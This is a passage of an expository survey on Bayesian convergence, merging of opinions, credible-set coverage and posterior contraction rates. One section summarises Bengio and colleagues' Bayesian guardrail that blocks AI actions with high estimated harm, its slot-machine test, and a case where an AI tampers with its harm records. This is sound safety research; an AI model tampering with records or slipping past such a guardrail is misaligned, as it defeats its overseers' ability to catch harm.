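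Luciano Pomatto and Alvaro Sandroni argued in 2018 that Belot's concern extends to finite additivity, because some finitely additive probabilities also guarantee success in a hard class of inference problems. Nielsen and Stewart reply that other finitely additive probabilities leave room for doubt, and that this is enough to answer the concern. They prove that for any prior there is a finitely additive probability that agrees with it on every event about finitely many observations but gives probability one to every set whose complement is meagre.

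The counterpart of a fair coin shows how little this modesty changes. For any later toss we fix, however distant, the probability that the share of heads exceeds 60% at some point between toss 10,000 and that toss is below 10⁻⁸⁵, just as for the ordinary fair coin. Yet the probability that it exceeds 60% at some point after toss 10,000, with no last toss set, is exactly 1. A modest and an immodest observer would therefore make the same forecasts for any finite experiment, so no such experiment could show which of them is right.

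This supports Huttegger's main reply, that infinite sequences are useful idealisations of long finite ones and that nobody observes a complete infinite sequence. Huttegger concedes that convergence theorems therefore need careful interpretation. In *Rethinking Convergence to the Truth* (2022), Huttegger goes further and grants that standard probability theory cannot adequately express the idea that finite investigation can never reach some hypotheses, and proposes a nonstandard theory of probability instead.

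Brian Weatherson argued in 2015 that Bayesians who want to be modest should use imprecise probabilities, which replace a single prior with a set of priors. Convergence is then no longer guaranteed. For example, if the set contains all Beta priors for a coin, the forecasts for the next toss still range over every value between 0 and 1 after any amount of data, so the observer learns nothing about the next toss. The set as a whole never converges, even though each prior in it implies certainty of convergence.

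Whether Belot's phenomenon occurs also depends on the question. *Pride and Probability* (2024) identifies classes of problems for which Bayesian convergence is topologically typical, but shows that every sufficiently complex class includes problems for which it is atypical. For instance, an observer who treats the digits as coin tosses with a uniform prior, and asks whether a one will ever appear, is wrong about only the all-zeros sequence.

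The replies make a good case against using topology to decide how confident a person should be, but they do not answer the circularity objection. That objection does not depend on topology, and Ann and Ben are still certain of incompatible things.

### When opinions merge

Savage's own result covers finitely many people and finitely many hypotheses, with each person giving every hypothesis positive probability. David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved a much more general theorem in 1962. Let P and Q be two people's countably additive probabilities for an infinite sequence of observations, which need not be i.i.d. Suppose P and Q agree on which events have probability zero. Then, with probability one under both P and Q,

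the largest value of |P(A | X₁, …, Xₙ) − Q(A | X₁, …, Xₙ)| → 0,

where A ranges over all events, including those that depend on the whole infinite future.

The reason is that the likelihood ratio Q(X₁, …, Xₙ)/P(X₁, …, Xₙ) is a martingale under P. It converges, and because P and Q agree on the null events, its limit is positive and finite with probability one. Once the ratio is close to its limit, further observations are likely to multiply it by a factor close to 1. The two people then give nearly the same probability to any future event.

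For i.i.d. data with an identifiable parameter, the condition holds exactly when the two priors have the same null sets. Suppose one person has a uniform prior for a coin's probability of heads and another has a Beta(20, 20) prior, which is the uniform prior updated on 19 heads and 19 tails. After 700 heads in 1,000 tosses, their probabilities of heads on the next toss are 0.700 and 0.692. Their probabilities for other future events can still differ by up to about 0.20, as they do for the event that the long-run share of heads exceeds 0.696. After 70,000 heads in 100,000 tosses, the largest difference is about 0.02.

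People with different priors can come to agree on a false distribution. In Freedman and Diaconis's mixture, the posterior converges to the false distribution φ when the true distribution has a very heavy tail. If one person gives φ a prior weight of one half and another one tenth, both become certain of φ.

The condition on null events is also hard to meet. Ann and Ben violate it, and they will always disagree completely about whether the long-run share of heads is a fraction. Diaconis and Freedman note that Dirichlet process priors usually violate it too. For example, suppose two people use Dirichlet process priors with the same continuous prior guess but concentrations of 1 and 2. In a million observations, the first expects about 14 distinct values and the second about 27. As the number of observations n grows, the number of distinct values divided by log n tends to the concentration,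 so each person is certain of a different limit.

Even when the condition holds for every pair in a large community, the whole community need not agree at any one time. For example, a community might have one member with a Beta(a, a) prior on a coin's probability of heads for every a > 0. The members all agree on which events have probability zero, so any two will merge. But after 700 heads in 1,000 tosses, the member with a = 1 million still forecasts heads with probability 0.5001, and after any number of tosses some members' forecasts have hardly moved. Mark Schervish and Teddy Seidenfeld showed in 1990 that the guaranteed form of merging becomes weaker as the community grows.

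Cisewski and colleagues turn this into a standard of modesty to replace Belot's. A belief is more modest if shared evidence can bring its holder into agreement with a wider community. Someone who thinks every morning that the world will probably end that afternoon can reach agreement only with people who think the same. Following Isaac Levi, Cisewski and colleagues suggest that people who disagree about null events each give some weight to the others' priors. If Ann and Ben each moved 1% of their prior to the other's, Blackwell and Dubins's theorem would apply. But this changes their priors, so it does not support the claim that their original choice of priors was harmless.

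### Consistency as agreement with others

Although Ann and Ben never agree on whether θ is a fraction, their forecasts for the next toss, or for the next hundred, do become indistinguishable. Diaconis and Freedman call this weak-star merging. It requires the two forecasts of the future to become indistinguishable only in the sense of weak convergence. Their theorem connects it to consistency:

Suppose that different parameters correspond to different distributions, and that parameters are close exactly when their distributions are close in the weak sense. Then a prior μ is consistent at every possible true parameter if and only if, for every other prior ν, a person who holds ν is certain that the forecasts from μ and ν will merge in the weak sense.

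If μ is consistent, its posterior converges to the true parameter for every parameter value. By Doob's theorem, the holder of ν is certain that the posterior from ν will also converge to the true parameter. The two forecasts therefore approach the same distribution. For the converse, let ν put all its mass on one value θ₀. Its holder always forecasts independent draws from the distribution for θ₀. If the forecasts merge, those from μ must approach the same forecast, so the posterior from μ must concentrate at θ₀. Since θ₀ was arbitrary, μ is consistent everywhere.

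The theorem concerns forecasts of the whole future because agreement on the next observation would be too weak. A posterior split evenly between coins with θ = 0.2 and θ = 0.8 gives heads on the next toss a probability of 0.5, just as a fair coin does. But it gives two heads in a row a probability of 0.34, compared with 0.25 for a fair coin.

Diaconis and Freedman proved this theorem to explain why subjectivists should care about consistency. The Bayesians they call "classical" believe in a true parameter, so they want to find it. Subjectivists such as de Finetti and Savage treat probabilities as degrees of belief and do not accept that there is a true distribution. The theorem restates consistency without referring to a true distribution, as a prediction that other people make about future agreement.

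This theorem avoids part of the circularity because it is the other people who are certain that the forecasts will merge. By Doob's theorem, holders of μ are confident in μ whether or not it is consistent. But if μ is inconsistent at some θ₀, a person convinced of θ₀ will not be certain that the forecasts will merge. Consistency therefore supports the third premise of the argument for harmless priors, but only in the weak sense of merging and only for priors that are consistent.

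### A sincere prior and a convenient one

How useful the theorems are to a person depends on where the prior came from. Diaconis and Freedman say that a statistician with a sharply defined prior opinion should use it, and that inconsistency on a set of prior probability zero is then "an irrelevant nuisance". If Ann really is certain that θ is a fraction, she has no reason to guard against irrational values.

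Most statisticians are in a different position. They may know the rough size of an important parameter, but many priors fit that knowledge, and they choose one that makes the calculations easy. The prior's null sets are by-products of that choice and do not reflect the statistician's beliefs. In Linero's example, an analyst with only a rough idea of a Dirichlet process's concentration could choose any of three priors for it, and for continuous data that choice determines whether the forecast converges to the truth. Doob's theorem applies to all three priors, but the analyst does not hold the certainties that any of them implies.

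Choosing a prior for convenience does little harm when the model is smooth and has only a few parameters, because the data eventually outweigh the details of the prior. Diaconis and Freedman warn that in high-dimensional problems the prior can dominate however much data there is. They therefore advise against using nonparametric priors mechanically.

Frequentists have their own reasons to use priors. Abraham Wald and others showed that every admissible method is approximately Bayesian. A method is admissible if no other method does at least as well under every possible true distribution and better under at least one. Frequentists use the prior as a tool for producing good methods, so they have no reason to ignore a distribution because it lies in a set of prior probability zero. They therefore need a proof of consistency at every distribution that might be the true one.

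### Testing a prior on imagined data

Diaconis and Freedman's "what if" method helps people check whether a convenient prior expresses what they think. They compute the posterior for invented data and revise the prior if they would not accept that posterior as their opinion. The method suits subjectivists because it requires no true distribution. By Bayes' rule, a prior already commits its holder to a posterior for every possible data set, and the method reveals some of these commitments.

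The most useful data to imagine are those at which the posterior is most sensitive to the prior. Diaconis and Freedman measure this sensitivity by the derivative of the posterior with respect to the prior. If no single parameter value has positive prior probability, the size of the derivative is

(highest likelihood of the data under any hypothesis) ÷ (likelihood averaged over the prior).

Suppose the prior for a normal mean is itself normal with mean 0 and variance 1, and there is one observation x with variance 1. The ratio of the maximum likelihood to the marginal likelihood is then √2 × exp(x²/4), which is 1.4 at x = 0 and 733 at x = 5. At x = 5 the posterior mean is 2.5, but moving one thousandth of the prior mass to the value 5 would give that value 42% of the posterior. At x = 0, moving the same amount to the value 0 would give it 0.14%. Imagining an observation of 5, unlike an observation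 of 0, therefore forces a person to decide how thick the tails of the prior should be.

The method can also reveal a problem with the mixture of φ and the stick-breaking prior. If four of 20 imagined throws show face 1 and one shows a number above 5 trillion, the posterior puts almost all its probability on φ, so the predictive probability of face 1 is only 0.01. Someone who really believes that only φ could produce such a large number should accept this forecast, but someone who chose the mixture because it is a standard form for testing hypotheses will probably reject it and change the prior.

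A "what if" test does not establish whether a prior is consistent. The version of this mixture with independent cuts after face 1,000 is consistent at every truth, but its posterior still strongly favours φ after 10,000 throws. A test with 10,000 imagined throws would therefore reject this repaired prior too, which is the right result for someone who expects to have only 10,000 throws.

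## Guarantees that hold at every sample size

Consistency concerns only the limit, so a consistent posterior can still be very bad at any given sample size. For example, a prior could put probability 10⁻⁵⁰ on a uniform distribution over θ, a coin's probability of heads, and the rest on θ = 1/2. Its support is the whole interval from 0 to 1, so the posterior is consistent at every θ. But after 700 heads in 1,000 tosses, the posterior probability that the coin is biased is only about 2 × 10⁻¹⁶. After 1,400 heads in 2,000 tosses, the odds are about 10²⁰ to 1 against a fair coin. Replacing 10⁻⁵⁰ with a small enough number can delay this reversal past any given sample size.

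A guarantee for a fixed sample size therefore needs a further assumption. For example, the log(1/w) bound on total forecast error assumes that the truth has prior probability w.

### Credible sets when the truth comes from the prior

A 90% credible set is a set of parameter values with posterior probability 0.9. If θ is drawn from the prior, such a set contains θ with probability exactly 0.9 at every sample size n. This probability is 0.9 given any particular data set, by definition, so it is also 0.9 when averaged over all data sets. This requires neither i.i.d. data nor consistency. If the data depend only on a + b, the posterior for a never concentrates, but its 90% intervals still contain a 90% of the time.

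Freedman considered Doob's theorem completely satisfactory under the same assumption about nature. But the 90% is an average over the prior, and the figure for a particular true parameter can be very different.

Suppose a coin's probability of heads, θ, has a uniform prior, and we toss the coin 10 times. The central 90% interval leaves out 5% of the posterior at each end. If no heads appear, the posterior is Beta(1, 11) and the interval runs from 1 − 0.95^(1/11) ≈ 0.0047 to 0.238. Any heads move the interval upwards, so it never contains a true θ below 0.0046.

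| True θ | Chance that the interval contains it |
|---|---|
| 0.004 | 0% |
| 0.01 | 90% |
| 0.03 | 74% |
| 0.1 | 93% |
| 0.5 | 89% |
| 0.7 | 92% |

Averaged over all θ from 0 to 1, the chance is exactly 90%. But if an inspector uses this prior and tests 10 items from each batch in a factory where every defect rate is below 0.4%, the interval will miss the true rate for every batch. The inspector could avoid this by using the interval from 0 to 0.189 when the sample has no defects, which also has posterior probability 0.9 and contains all rates below 0.4%. The average would still be 90%, so this choice would miss some higher rates more often.

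The average coverage also stays at 90% if the experimenter uses the data to decide when to stop, but coverage for a fixed truth can fall to zero. An experimenter who tosses a fair coin until the 90% interval excludes one half will succeed with probability one, because the surplus of heads or tails eventually exceeds any fixed multiple of √n, while the interval allows only for a surplus proportional to √n. The average is unaffected because an exactly fair coin has probability zero under the uniform prior.

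### A floor under the true hypothesis

Another guarantee holds for a fixed true hypothesis. If that hypothesis has prior probability w, then with probability at least 1 − δ its posterior probability never falls below δw. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues prove this in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (2024) by tracking the reciprocal of the posterior probability as data accumulate.

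Let wₙ be the current posterior probability of the true hypothesis p, and let f be the Bayesian's forecast for the next observation. If that observation is x, Bayes' rule changes wₙ to wₙp(x)/f(x), whose reciprocal is f(x)/(wₙp(x)). Since x comes from p, the expected reciprocal is

Σ p(x) × f(x)/(wₙp(x)) = (1/wₙ) Σ f(x) ≤ 1/wₙ,

where the sums run over the outcomes that are possible under p. The reciprocal therefore does not increase on average. For example, suppose the true coin has θ = 0.7 and prior probability 0.01, and a fair coin has the remaining 0.99. The reciprocal starts at 100. Heads lower it to 71.7 and tails raise it to 166, and 0.7 × 71.7 + 0.3 × 166 = 100.

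Ville's inequality completes the proof. If a positive quantity does not increase on average, the probability that it ever reaches c times its starting value is at most 1/c. Otherwise, someone could make an expected profit by buying it at the start and selling it when it reached that level. With a prior probability of 0.01 and δ = 0.05, the reciprocal of the posterior probability of the truth starts at 100 and has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 2,000. So with probability at least 95%, the posterior probability of the truth never falls below 0.0005.

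In the two-coin example, the probability of ever falling that low is between 3% and 5%, so the bound is close. Bengio and colleagues also construct a case in which the bound can hardly be improved. The first observation is always 1 under the false hypothesis and is 1 with probability δ under the true one. All later observations are fair coin tosses under both, so they don't change the posterior. For w = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, there is therefore a 5% chance that the posterior probability of the truth drops to 0.000505 and stays there.

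As this case shows, a lower bound is much weaker than convergence. It also holds more generally, since the data need not be i.i.d. and the hypotheses need not differ. If the data are i.i.d. and the hypotheses form a countable list of different distributions, the posterior probability of the truth also tends to 1, by the corollary of Doob's theorem.

The same proof works for prior densities. With probability at least 1 − δ, the posterior density at the true θ never falls below δ times the prior density there. A uniform prior for a coin has density 1, so with probability at least 90%, the set of θ values with posterior density at least 0.1 contains the true θ at every sample size. This holds for every θ, including those that the central interval always misses, and for every stopping rule. The resulting interval is wider than the central credible interval. After 7 heads in 10 tosses, it runs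 from 0.30 to 0.95, while the central interval runs from 0.44 to 0.86. Statisticians call such a sequence of sets a confidence sequence.

### Bounds for every sequence of throws

The floor can fail with probability δ, but Diaconis and Freedman's theorem on dice with finitely many faces, in *On the Uniform Consistency of Bayes Estimates for Multinomial Probabilities*, has no such failure probability.

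Fudenberg, Lanzani and Strack (2023), in *Pathwise concentration bounds for Bayesian beliefs*, state it as follows. Let φ be a function that assigns a positive number to each distance ε. A prior is φ-positive if, for every ε and every distribution on the faces, the distributions within total variation distance ε of it have prior probability at least φ(ε). Then for every φ and every ε between 0 and 1, there are positive constants A and g such that

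(posterior probability within ε of the observed proportions) ÷ (posterior probability of the rest) ≥ A e^(gn)

for every φ-positive prior, every n and every sequence of n throws.

For a coin with a uniform prior, we can derive an explicit bound. The posterior density at θ is the probability of the tosses under θ divided by the Bayesian's probability for them. By the log(n + 1) bound on excess log loss, the latter is at least 1/(n + 1) times the probability under the best-fitting coin, whose chance of heads is the observed share k/n. The probability under θ is e^(−nD) times that of the best-fitting coin, where D is the KL divergence from the best-fitting coin to θ and is at least 2(θ − k/n)². Therefore

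posterior probability of being more than ε from k/n ≤ (n + 1) e^(−2nε²).

For 1,000 tosses and ε = 0.1, this is about two in a million. It holds even if heads and tails alternate or an opponent chooses the sequence.

By Hoeffding's inequality, the share of heads in 1,000 independent tosses is within 0.1 of the true θ except with probability at most 4 × 10⁻⁹. So after 1,000 tosses, all but two millionths of the posterior almost certainly lies within 0.2 of the true θ. This form of consistency holds for every θ and at a definite sample size.

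It cannot extend to the infinite die, because no prior there is φ-positive. For each face, there is a die that always lands on it. Any two of these dice are at total variation distance 1, so the neighbourhoods of radius 1/3 around them do not overlap. A φ-positive prior would have to give each of these infinitely many neighbourhoods a probability of at least φ(1/3), and the probabilities would sum to more than 1.

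The condition also excludes any prior on a finite list of hypotheses. Fudenberg and colleagues therefore require φ-positivity only around the distributions in the prior's support. The posterior then concentrates on the hypotheses whose KL divergence from the observed proportions is within ε of the minimum over the support. For a finite list, a direct calculation shows that all the other hypotheses together have posterior probability at most e^(−εn)/w, where w is the smallest prior probability on the list. With 100 equally probable hypotheses, ε = 0.05 and 400 observations, this bound is about 2 × 10⁻⁷.

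The hypotheses that fit almost equally well can be far apart. In an example from the same paper, two coins with θ = 1/4 and θ = 3/4 have equal prior probability, and the data alternate between heads and tails. The posterior odds are 1 to 1 after an even number of tosses and 3 to 1 for the coin that favours the extra outcome after an odd number, so the posterior never concentrates on either coin, however long the sequence.

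Economists use bounds of this kind because people's decisions affect what they observe. A bound that holds only with high probability could fail for exactly the people who stop looking because of misleading data. In 2020 Gonçalves used the 1990 theorem to study players who pay to sample their opponents' strategies before a game. Because the theorem covers every sequence of observations, there is a fixed limit on how long any player will keep sampling.

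### Rare outcomes

An error of 0.1 is useless for an outcome that happens once in 1,000 trials. Fudenberg, He and Imhof (2016), in *Bayesian Posteriors For Arbitrarily Rare Events*, study the error as a percentage of the true probability. They start from bounds on the posterior mean that hold for every data sequence. One version covers mixtures of Dirichlet distributions, which generalise Beta distributions to dice with K faces. If all their parameters lie between a and A, then

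(nᵢ + a)/(n + KA) ≤ posterior mean for face i ≤ (nᵢ + A)/(n + Ka),

where nᵢ of the n throws show face i. For a coin with a = 0.5 and A = 5, 700 heads in 1,000 tosses put the posterior mean between 0.694 and 0.704, whatever the mixture.

Their main result covers priors whose density behaves like a power of p when the outcome's probability p is small. For every ε, the relative error of the posterior mean is below ε with probability at least 1 − ε once the expected number of occurrences, np, reaches a constant N. N depends on the prior and on ε but not on p. The 1990 theorem gives the same conclusion only if np exceeds a threshold proportional to 1/p, so it requires far larger samples for rare outcomes.

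For a coin with a uniform prior, N = 2/ε³ expected occurrences are enough. With ε = 10%, that means 2,000, or 2 million trials for an outcome with probability 1/1,000. This threshold is conservative, since a normal approximation suggests about 270 expected occurrences are enough.

The result fails for a prior density proportional to e^(−1/p), a factor that also appears in the smooth half of the prior in Barron and colleagues' counterexample. Suppose the true probability is 1 in 10,000 and a million trials produce 100 occurrences. The posterior mean is about 0.00105, which is ten times too high, while a uniform prior gives 0.000101. The e^(−1/p) prior gives small values of p so little probability that the number of trials needed for an accurate estimate grows like 1/p². The posterior is still consistent at every p, so the problem shows up only in a finite-sample calculation.

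### Different experiments and one rival

Scientific evidence often comes from a series of different experiments. James Hawthorne's likelihood ratio convergence theorem, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, applies to such a series if the results are independent under each hypothesis. It compares the true hypothesis with one rival and does not use a prior.

The first part of the theorem concerns results that the rival rules out. Suppose that in each of m experiments, the true hypothesis gives probability at least δ to outcomes that are impossible under the rival. Then the probability that at least one of these outcomes occurs and refutes the rival is at least

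1 − (1 − δ)ᵐ.

With δ = 0.1 and 19 experiments, this is 0.865. In the same way, if protons decay very rarely, observing enough of them can refute a theory on which they never decay.

The second part concerns n experiments in which the rival rules out nothing that could happen. Let D be the KL divergence from the true hypothesis to the rival, averaged over the experiments and measured in bits. Suppose that for some γ below 1/e² ≈ 0.135, the rival gives every possible outcome at least γ times its true probability. Take any ε below 1 for which D > log₂(1/ε)/n. Then the probability that the likelihood ratio of the rival to the truth is below ε exceeds

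1 − (1/n) × (log₂ γ)² ÷ (D − log₂(1/ε)/n)².

If the true coin has θ = 0.7 and the rival hypothesis is a fair coin, D is 0.119 bits and we can take γ = 1/8. The theorem guarantees that the likelihood ratio will be below 1/1,024 with probability at least 24% after 1,000 tosses and at least 93% after 10,000. The actual chance that the ratio is not below 1/1,024 after 1,000 tosses is about one in a billion. The encyclopedia calls the bound overly cautious. The bound has the form of Chebyshev's inequality, which uses only the variance of the log likelihood ratio. Hoeffding's inequality uses its range instead, and limits the chance of failure after 1,000 tosses to about one in 7 million.

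Hawthorne's version has the advantage of applying to every pair of hypotheses with given values of D and γ, so one can state it before knowing the hypotheses. It also answers the complaint that convergence requires an infinitely long run. But the guarantee is weak when D is small. If the rival is a coin with θ = 0.69, the bound stays below zero until about 78 million tosses. If there are infinitely many rivals arbitrarily close to the truth, no sample size is enough for all of them.

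### Bounding the risk of an AI system's actions

Bengio and colleagues use these ideas to design a guardrail, a check that runs before an AI system acts and blocks any action whose probability of causing harm is too high. The true probability of harm depends on which of countably many theories of the world is correct. They aim to compute an upper bound on this probability from the posterior alone.

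For i.i.d. data, one can select the theory with the largest product of posterior probability and predicted probability of harm. From some sample size N onwards, this theory predicts at least as high a probability of harm as the true theory does. This is because the true theory eventually has the highest posterior probability, by the countable case of Doob's theorem. After that, another theory can have a larger product only if it predicts a higher probability of harm.

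The theorem does not give a value for N, which depends on the true theory and the data, so someone using the guardrail cannot tell whether they have reached it. Before N, the bound can fail badly. Suppose the true theory has posterior probability 0.01 and gives an action a 90% chance of causing harm, while a false theory has posterior probability 0.99 and gives it a 5% chance. Multiplying each theory's posterior by its harm probability gives 0.009 for the true theory and 0.0495 for the false one, so the guardrail uses the false theory and puts the risk at 5%.

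Their second bound uses the floor on the true theory's posterior probability, so it holds at all times and does not need i.i.d. data. They rank the theories by posterior probability and keep each one whose probability is at least a fraction α of the combined probability of itself and all the theories ranked above it. If the true theory has prior probability w and α is below δw, then with probability at least 1 − δ the true theory is kept at all times, so the highest risk predicted by any kept theory is at least the true risk for every action considered.

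This protection makes the guardrail very cautious. With w = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, α must be below 0.0005, so a theory with a posterior probability of 0.1% can block an action that is safe under every other theory. The guardrail also requires a lower limit for w, which must be set without knowing which theory is true. A simpler version of the bound divides the largest product of posterior probability and predicted risk by δw. This can easily exceed 1, which makes the bound useless. For example, if a theory with posterior probability 0.5 predicts a 1% risk, the bound is at least 10.

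Bengio and colleagues tested the guardrails on a simulated slot machine with 10 arms. Each arm has a known list of ten zeros and ones. Its average reward is the number of positions where both its list and a hidden list have a one, and rewards are normally distributed around that average with variance 1. The agent starts with equal probabilities for all 1,024 possible hidden lists and tends to choose arms with high expected rewards. If a reward exceeds a threshold, the machine explodes and the episode ends, so the high rewards the agent seeks are also the dangerous ones. Each episode lasts at most 25 steps, and the results are averages over 10,000 episodes.

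With α near 0, the all-times guardrail rejected almost every action, so there were few explosions but also little reward. With α near 1, it rejected few actions and explosions were frequent. Raising the permitted risk increased the reward at first, but at 10% per action, explosions ended so many episodes early that the reward began to fall. Even a guardrail that used the true theory allowed many explosions at that level, since a 10% risk at each of 25 steps adds up to a 93% risk of an explosion. The i.i.d. guardrail was about as cautious as the all-times one with a low α, although the agent's choices changed as it learned, which violated the i.i.d. guardrail's assumptions.

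For intermediate values of α, the all-times guardrail performed much like one that used the posterior's average risk. Sometimes it had more explosions and less reward, and sometimes the reverse. In this experiment, it had no clear advantage over ordinary Bayesian forecasting at the settings where the agent could still earn much reward.

The theoretical guarantee also applies only to very small α. Each hidden list has prior probability 1/1,024, so a 95% guarantee requires α below about 0.00005, and above 0.001 the theorem guarantees nothing. At larger α, the guardrail still overestimated the risk much more often than the theorem requires. But when α was large, it usually underestimated the risk of actions whose true risk was 50%. Its good overall record came from less dangerous actions, where an underestimate would have mattered less.

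More data cannot remove every doubt about harm. Suppose one theory predicts when harm occurs and another predicts when the system's records show harm. As long as the records are accurate, both theories make the same predictions, so their posterior odds stay equal to their prior odds. With a small enough α, the guardrail very probably keeps both. If tampering with the records is harm under the true theory, the guardrail can then block the first attempt at tampering, even though no past observation distinguishes the two theories.

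## How much data convergence takes, and small samples in practice

Suppose a coin lands heads with probability 0.6. A Bayesian considers only this hypothesis and a fair coin, and starts with odds of a million to one in favour of the fair coin. In the log-odds formula, the prior contributes −13.8 nats and each toss adds 0.0201 on average, so the expected log odds reach zero, or even odds, after about 690 tosses. They reach 4.6, or odds of 99 to 1 in favour of the truth, after about 910 tosses.

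These are averages, and individual runs vary widely. After 910 tosses the log odds have a standard deviation of 6.0, which is larger than their expected value, so there is still a 23% chance that they favour the fair coin. It takes about 1,550 tosses to have a 95% chance of reaching 99 to 1.

The prior odds affect the number of tosses needed only through their logarithm, so starting at a billion to one takes about 340 more tosses than starting at a million to one. The distance between the hypotheses matters far more, because the evidence per toss shrinks with the square of that distance. If the true probability of heads is 0.51, getting from a million to one to even odds takes about 69,000 tosses.

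### Prior mass near the truth and the size of the model

With infinitely many hypotheses, some lie arbitrarily close to the truth, and speed means how fast the posterior narrows. The posterior contracts at rate εₙ if, for some constant M, the posterior probability of everything farther than Mεₙ from the truth tends to zero. Ghosal, Ghosh and van der Vaart (2000), in *Convergence Rates of Posterior Distributions*, prove that the posterior contracts at rate εₙ in Hellinger distance under two main conditions, where εₙ tends to zero and nεₙ² to infinity:

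- At most exp(nεₙ²) hypotheses can lie at a distance of εₙ or more from one another.
- The prior gives a probability of at least exp(−Cnεₙ²), for some constant C, to the hypotheses whose log likelihood ratio against the truth has a mean and a mean square of at most εₙ².

The first condition may ignore a set of hypotheses with extremely small prior probability.

The quantity nεₙ² is roughly the evidence, in nats, that n observations provide against a hypothesis at distance εₙ. The second condition limits the initial handicap of the neighbourhood of the truth, like the 13.8 nats in the coin example. The first limits the number of rival hypotheses that could fit the data well by luck. Chakraborty and Mallick, in *Bayesian asymptotics for nonparametric or high dimensional problems*, explain why the number of rivals matters. One covers the distant hypotheses with small balls and, for each ball,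 finds a test of the truth against it that has an exponentially small error probability. The combined test rejects the truth if any of these tests does, so its probability of a false rejection is at most the sum of their individual probabilities. That sum stays small only if there are not too many balls.

The rates follow from setting the logarithm of the number of balls equal to nε². For functions on an interval with slopes below a fixed limit, the logarithm grows like 1/ε, which gives ε = n^(−1/3). For such functions of d variables, it grows like (1/ε)ᵈ, and the rate is n^(−1/(d + 2)). With a fixed number of parameters, the logarithm grows only like log(1/ε). The basic theorem then gives a rate of 1/√n times a logarithmic factor, which a refined version removes.

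| Unknown distribution | Best rate | Extra data to halve the error | Extra data for a tenth of the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smooth family with a few parameters | n^(−1/2) | 4 times | 100 times |
| Density with two bounded derivatives | n^(−2/5) | 5.7 times | 316 times |
| Bounded decreasing density on an interval | n^(−1/3) | 8 times | 1,000 times |
| Density of 10 variables with bounded slope | n^(−1/12) | 4,096 times | a trillion times |

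To reach these rates, the prior must also spread its mass evenly enough. Ghosal and colleagues construct such a prior by covering the model with finite lists of densities, each list finer than the one before. Densities on the same list get equal weight, and the total weight of the nth list falls no faster than a power of n. For suitable models, the posterior then contracts at the best possible rate at every density in the model.

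Another of their priors models the logarithm of a density as polynomial pieces joined smoothly. For a density with two derivatives, the number of pieces should grow like n^(1/5), which is about ten pieces for 100,000 observations, up to a constant factor. Using fewer pieces makes the approximation too coarse, and using more leaves too few observations to estimate each one. Choosing the number this way requires knowing how smooth the density is.

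No posterior can contract faster than the best estimator converges. If more than half the posterior mass lies within εₙ of the truth, then the ball of radius εₙ with the most posterior mass must overlap the ball of the same radius around the truth, because their masses sum to more than 1. The centre of the first ball is therefore an estimate within 2εₙ of the truth.

Ghosal and colleagues suggest that Freedman and Diaconis's inconsistency examples may overemphasize cases where Bayesian estimation fails. Ghosal and colleagues' theorem supports this to the extent that good priors exist for many infinite-dimensional models, but one still has to check the prior-mass condition for the prior in use. Kleijn and van der Vaart showed that if the truth lies outside the model, similar conditions determine how fast the posterior approaches the hypotheses closest to the truth.

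### Why the prior fades in small models

For smooth models with a fixed number of parameters, the Bernstein–von Mises theorem describes the shape of the posterior as well as its width. The version in the textbook chapter *Bayes Procedures* requires tests that can separate the true parameter θ₀ from all distant values. The prior density must be continuous and positive around θ₀. The Fisher information I, which measures how quickly KL divergence grows away from θ₀, must also be positive.

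The posterior then approaches a normal distribution with variance 1/(nI), in total variation distance. Under further regularity conditions, this normal distribution is centred at the maximum likelihood estimate, the parameter value that fits the data best. For a coin, I = 1/[θ(1 − θ)], so the variance is θ(1 − θ)/n.

The prior's influence fades because the posterior concentrates in a region about 1/√n wide. A continuous prior density is almost constant across a region that small, and a constant cancels from Bayes' rule. With a Beta(20, 20) prior and 70% heads, the prior shifts the posterior mean by 0.0077 after 1,000 tosses, about half a posterior standard deviation. After 100,000 tosses, the shift is 0.00008, about a twentieth of a posterior standard deviation.

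At any fixed θ₀ that meets the conditions, a 95% credible interval therefore contains θ₀ with probability close to 95% when n is large. This is stronger than the exact 95% coverage that holds when averaged over parameter values drawn from the prior. The theorem does not give the sample size at which the approximation becomes good.

The condition on the prior density matters because a discrete prior gives a discrete posterior, whose total variation distance from every normal distribution is always 1. Such a posterior can still be consistent, even if the prior gives θ₀ no probability. For example, a prior that gives every fraction between 0 and 1 positive probability is consistent for a coin with θ₀ = 1/√2. *Bayes Procedures* states that a fixed discrete prior that gives θ₀ no probability cannot be consistent, which is correct for a finite list of parameter values but not in general.

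### No rate holds for every distribution

All the rates in the table assume a limit on how complicated the distribution can be. Without one, no method can even guarantee convergence in total variation. Devroye and Györfi (2002), in *Distribution and Density Estimation*, prove that for any sequence of estimates there is a distribution for which, with probability one, the total variation error exceeds 1/4 at every sample size.

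Their proof uses observations that consist of infinitely many binary digits. At some positions the digit is always 0, and at the others it is a fair coin toss. The task is to learn which positions are which. The probability that a given coin-toss position shows only zeros in 20 observations is 2⁻²⁰, about one in a million. If there are infinitely many such positions, some will show only zeros and be indistinguishable from the positions where the digit is always 0. The probability of a 0 at such a position is either 1 or 1/2, so any estimate of it is off by at least 1/4 in one of the two cases. Weak convergence is still possible, because it depends far more on the early digits than on the late ones.

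If the distribution has a density, a histogram converges to it in total variation, whatever the density is, as long as the cells shrink and their number grows more slowly than n. But convergence can be arbitrarily slow. Birgé (1986), in *On Estimating a Density Using Hellinger Distance and Some Other Strange Facts*, proved that for any sequence of estimates, and any sequence of numbers that starts low enough and tends to zero, there is a density at which the expected error exceeds the corresponding number at every sample size. The density lies between 0 and 2 on the interval from 0 to 1 and has derivatives of every order.

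For example, for every estimator there is a density f for which the expected value of ∫|fₙ − f| stays above 0.1/log log(n + 16) at every sample size n, where fₙ is the estimate from n observations. This bound falls from about 0.096 at the first observation to 0.033 at the billionth. Devroye showed in 1983 that the error can exceed such a sequence infinitely often. *Another proof of a slow convergence result of Birgé* (Devroye, 1995) gives a short proof of the stronger result.

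A Bayesian predictive density is an estimate of this kind, so the theorem applies to every prior. The bad density is smooth, but its derivatives can be enormous, so it can have ripples too fine for the available data to reveal, and still finer ones that matter at larger sample sizes. To guarantee a convergence rate, a statistician has to bound the ripples in advance, and no finite sample can confirm that the bound is right.

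Classification has the same limitation. Devroye and Lugosi (1995) report that for every sequence of classification rules, there is a distribution for which the error rate approaches the lowest possible rate arbitrarily slowly, at least along a subsequence of sample sizes.

### More parameters than the data can settle

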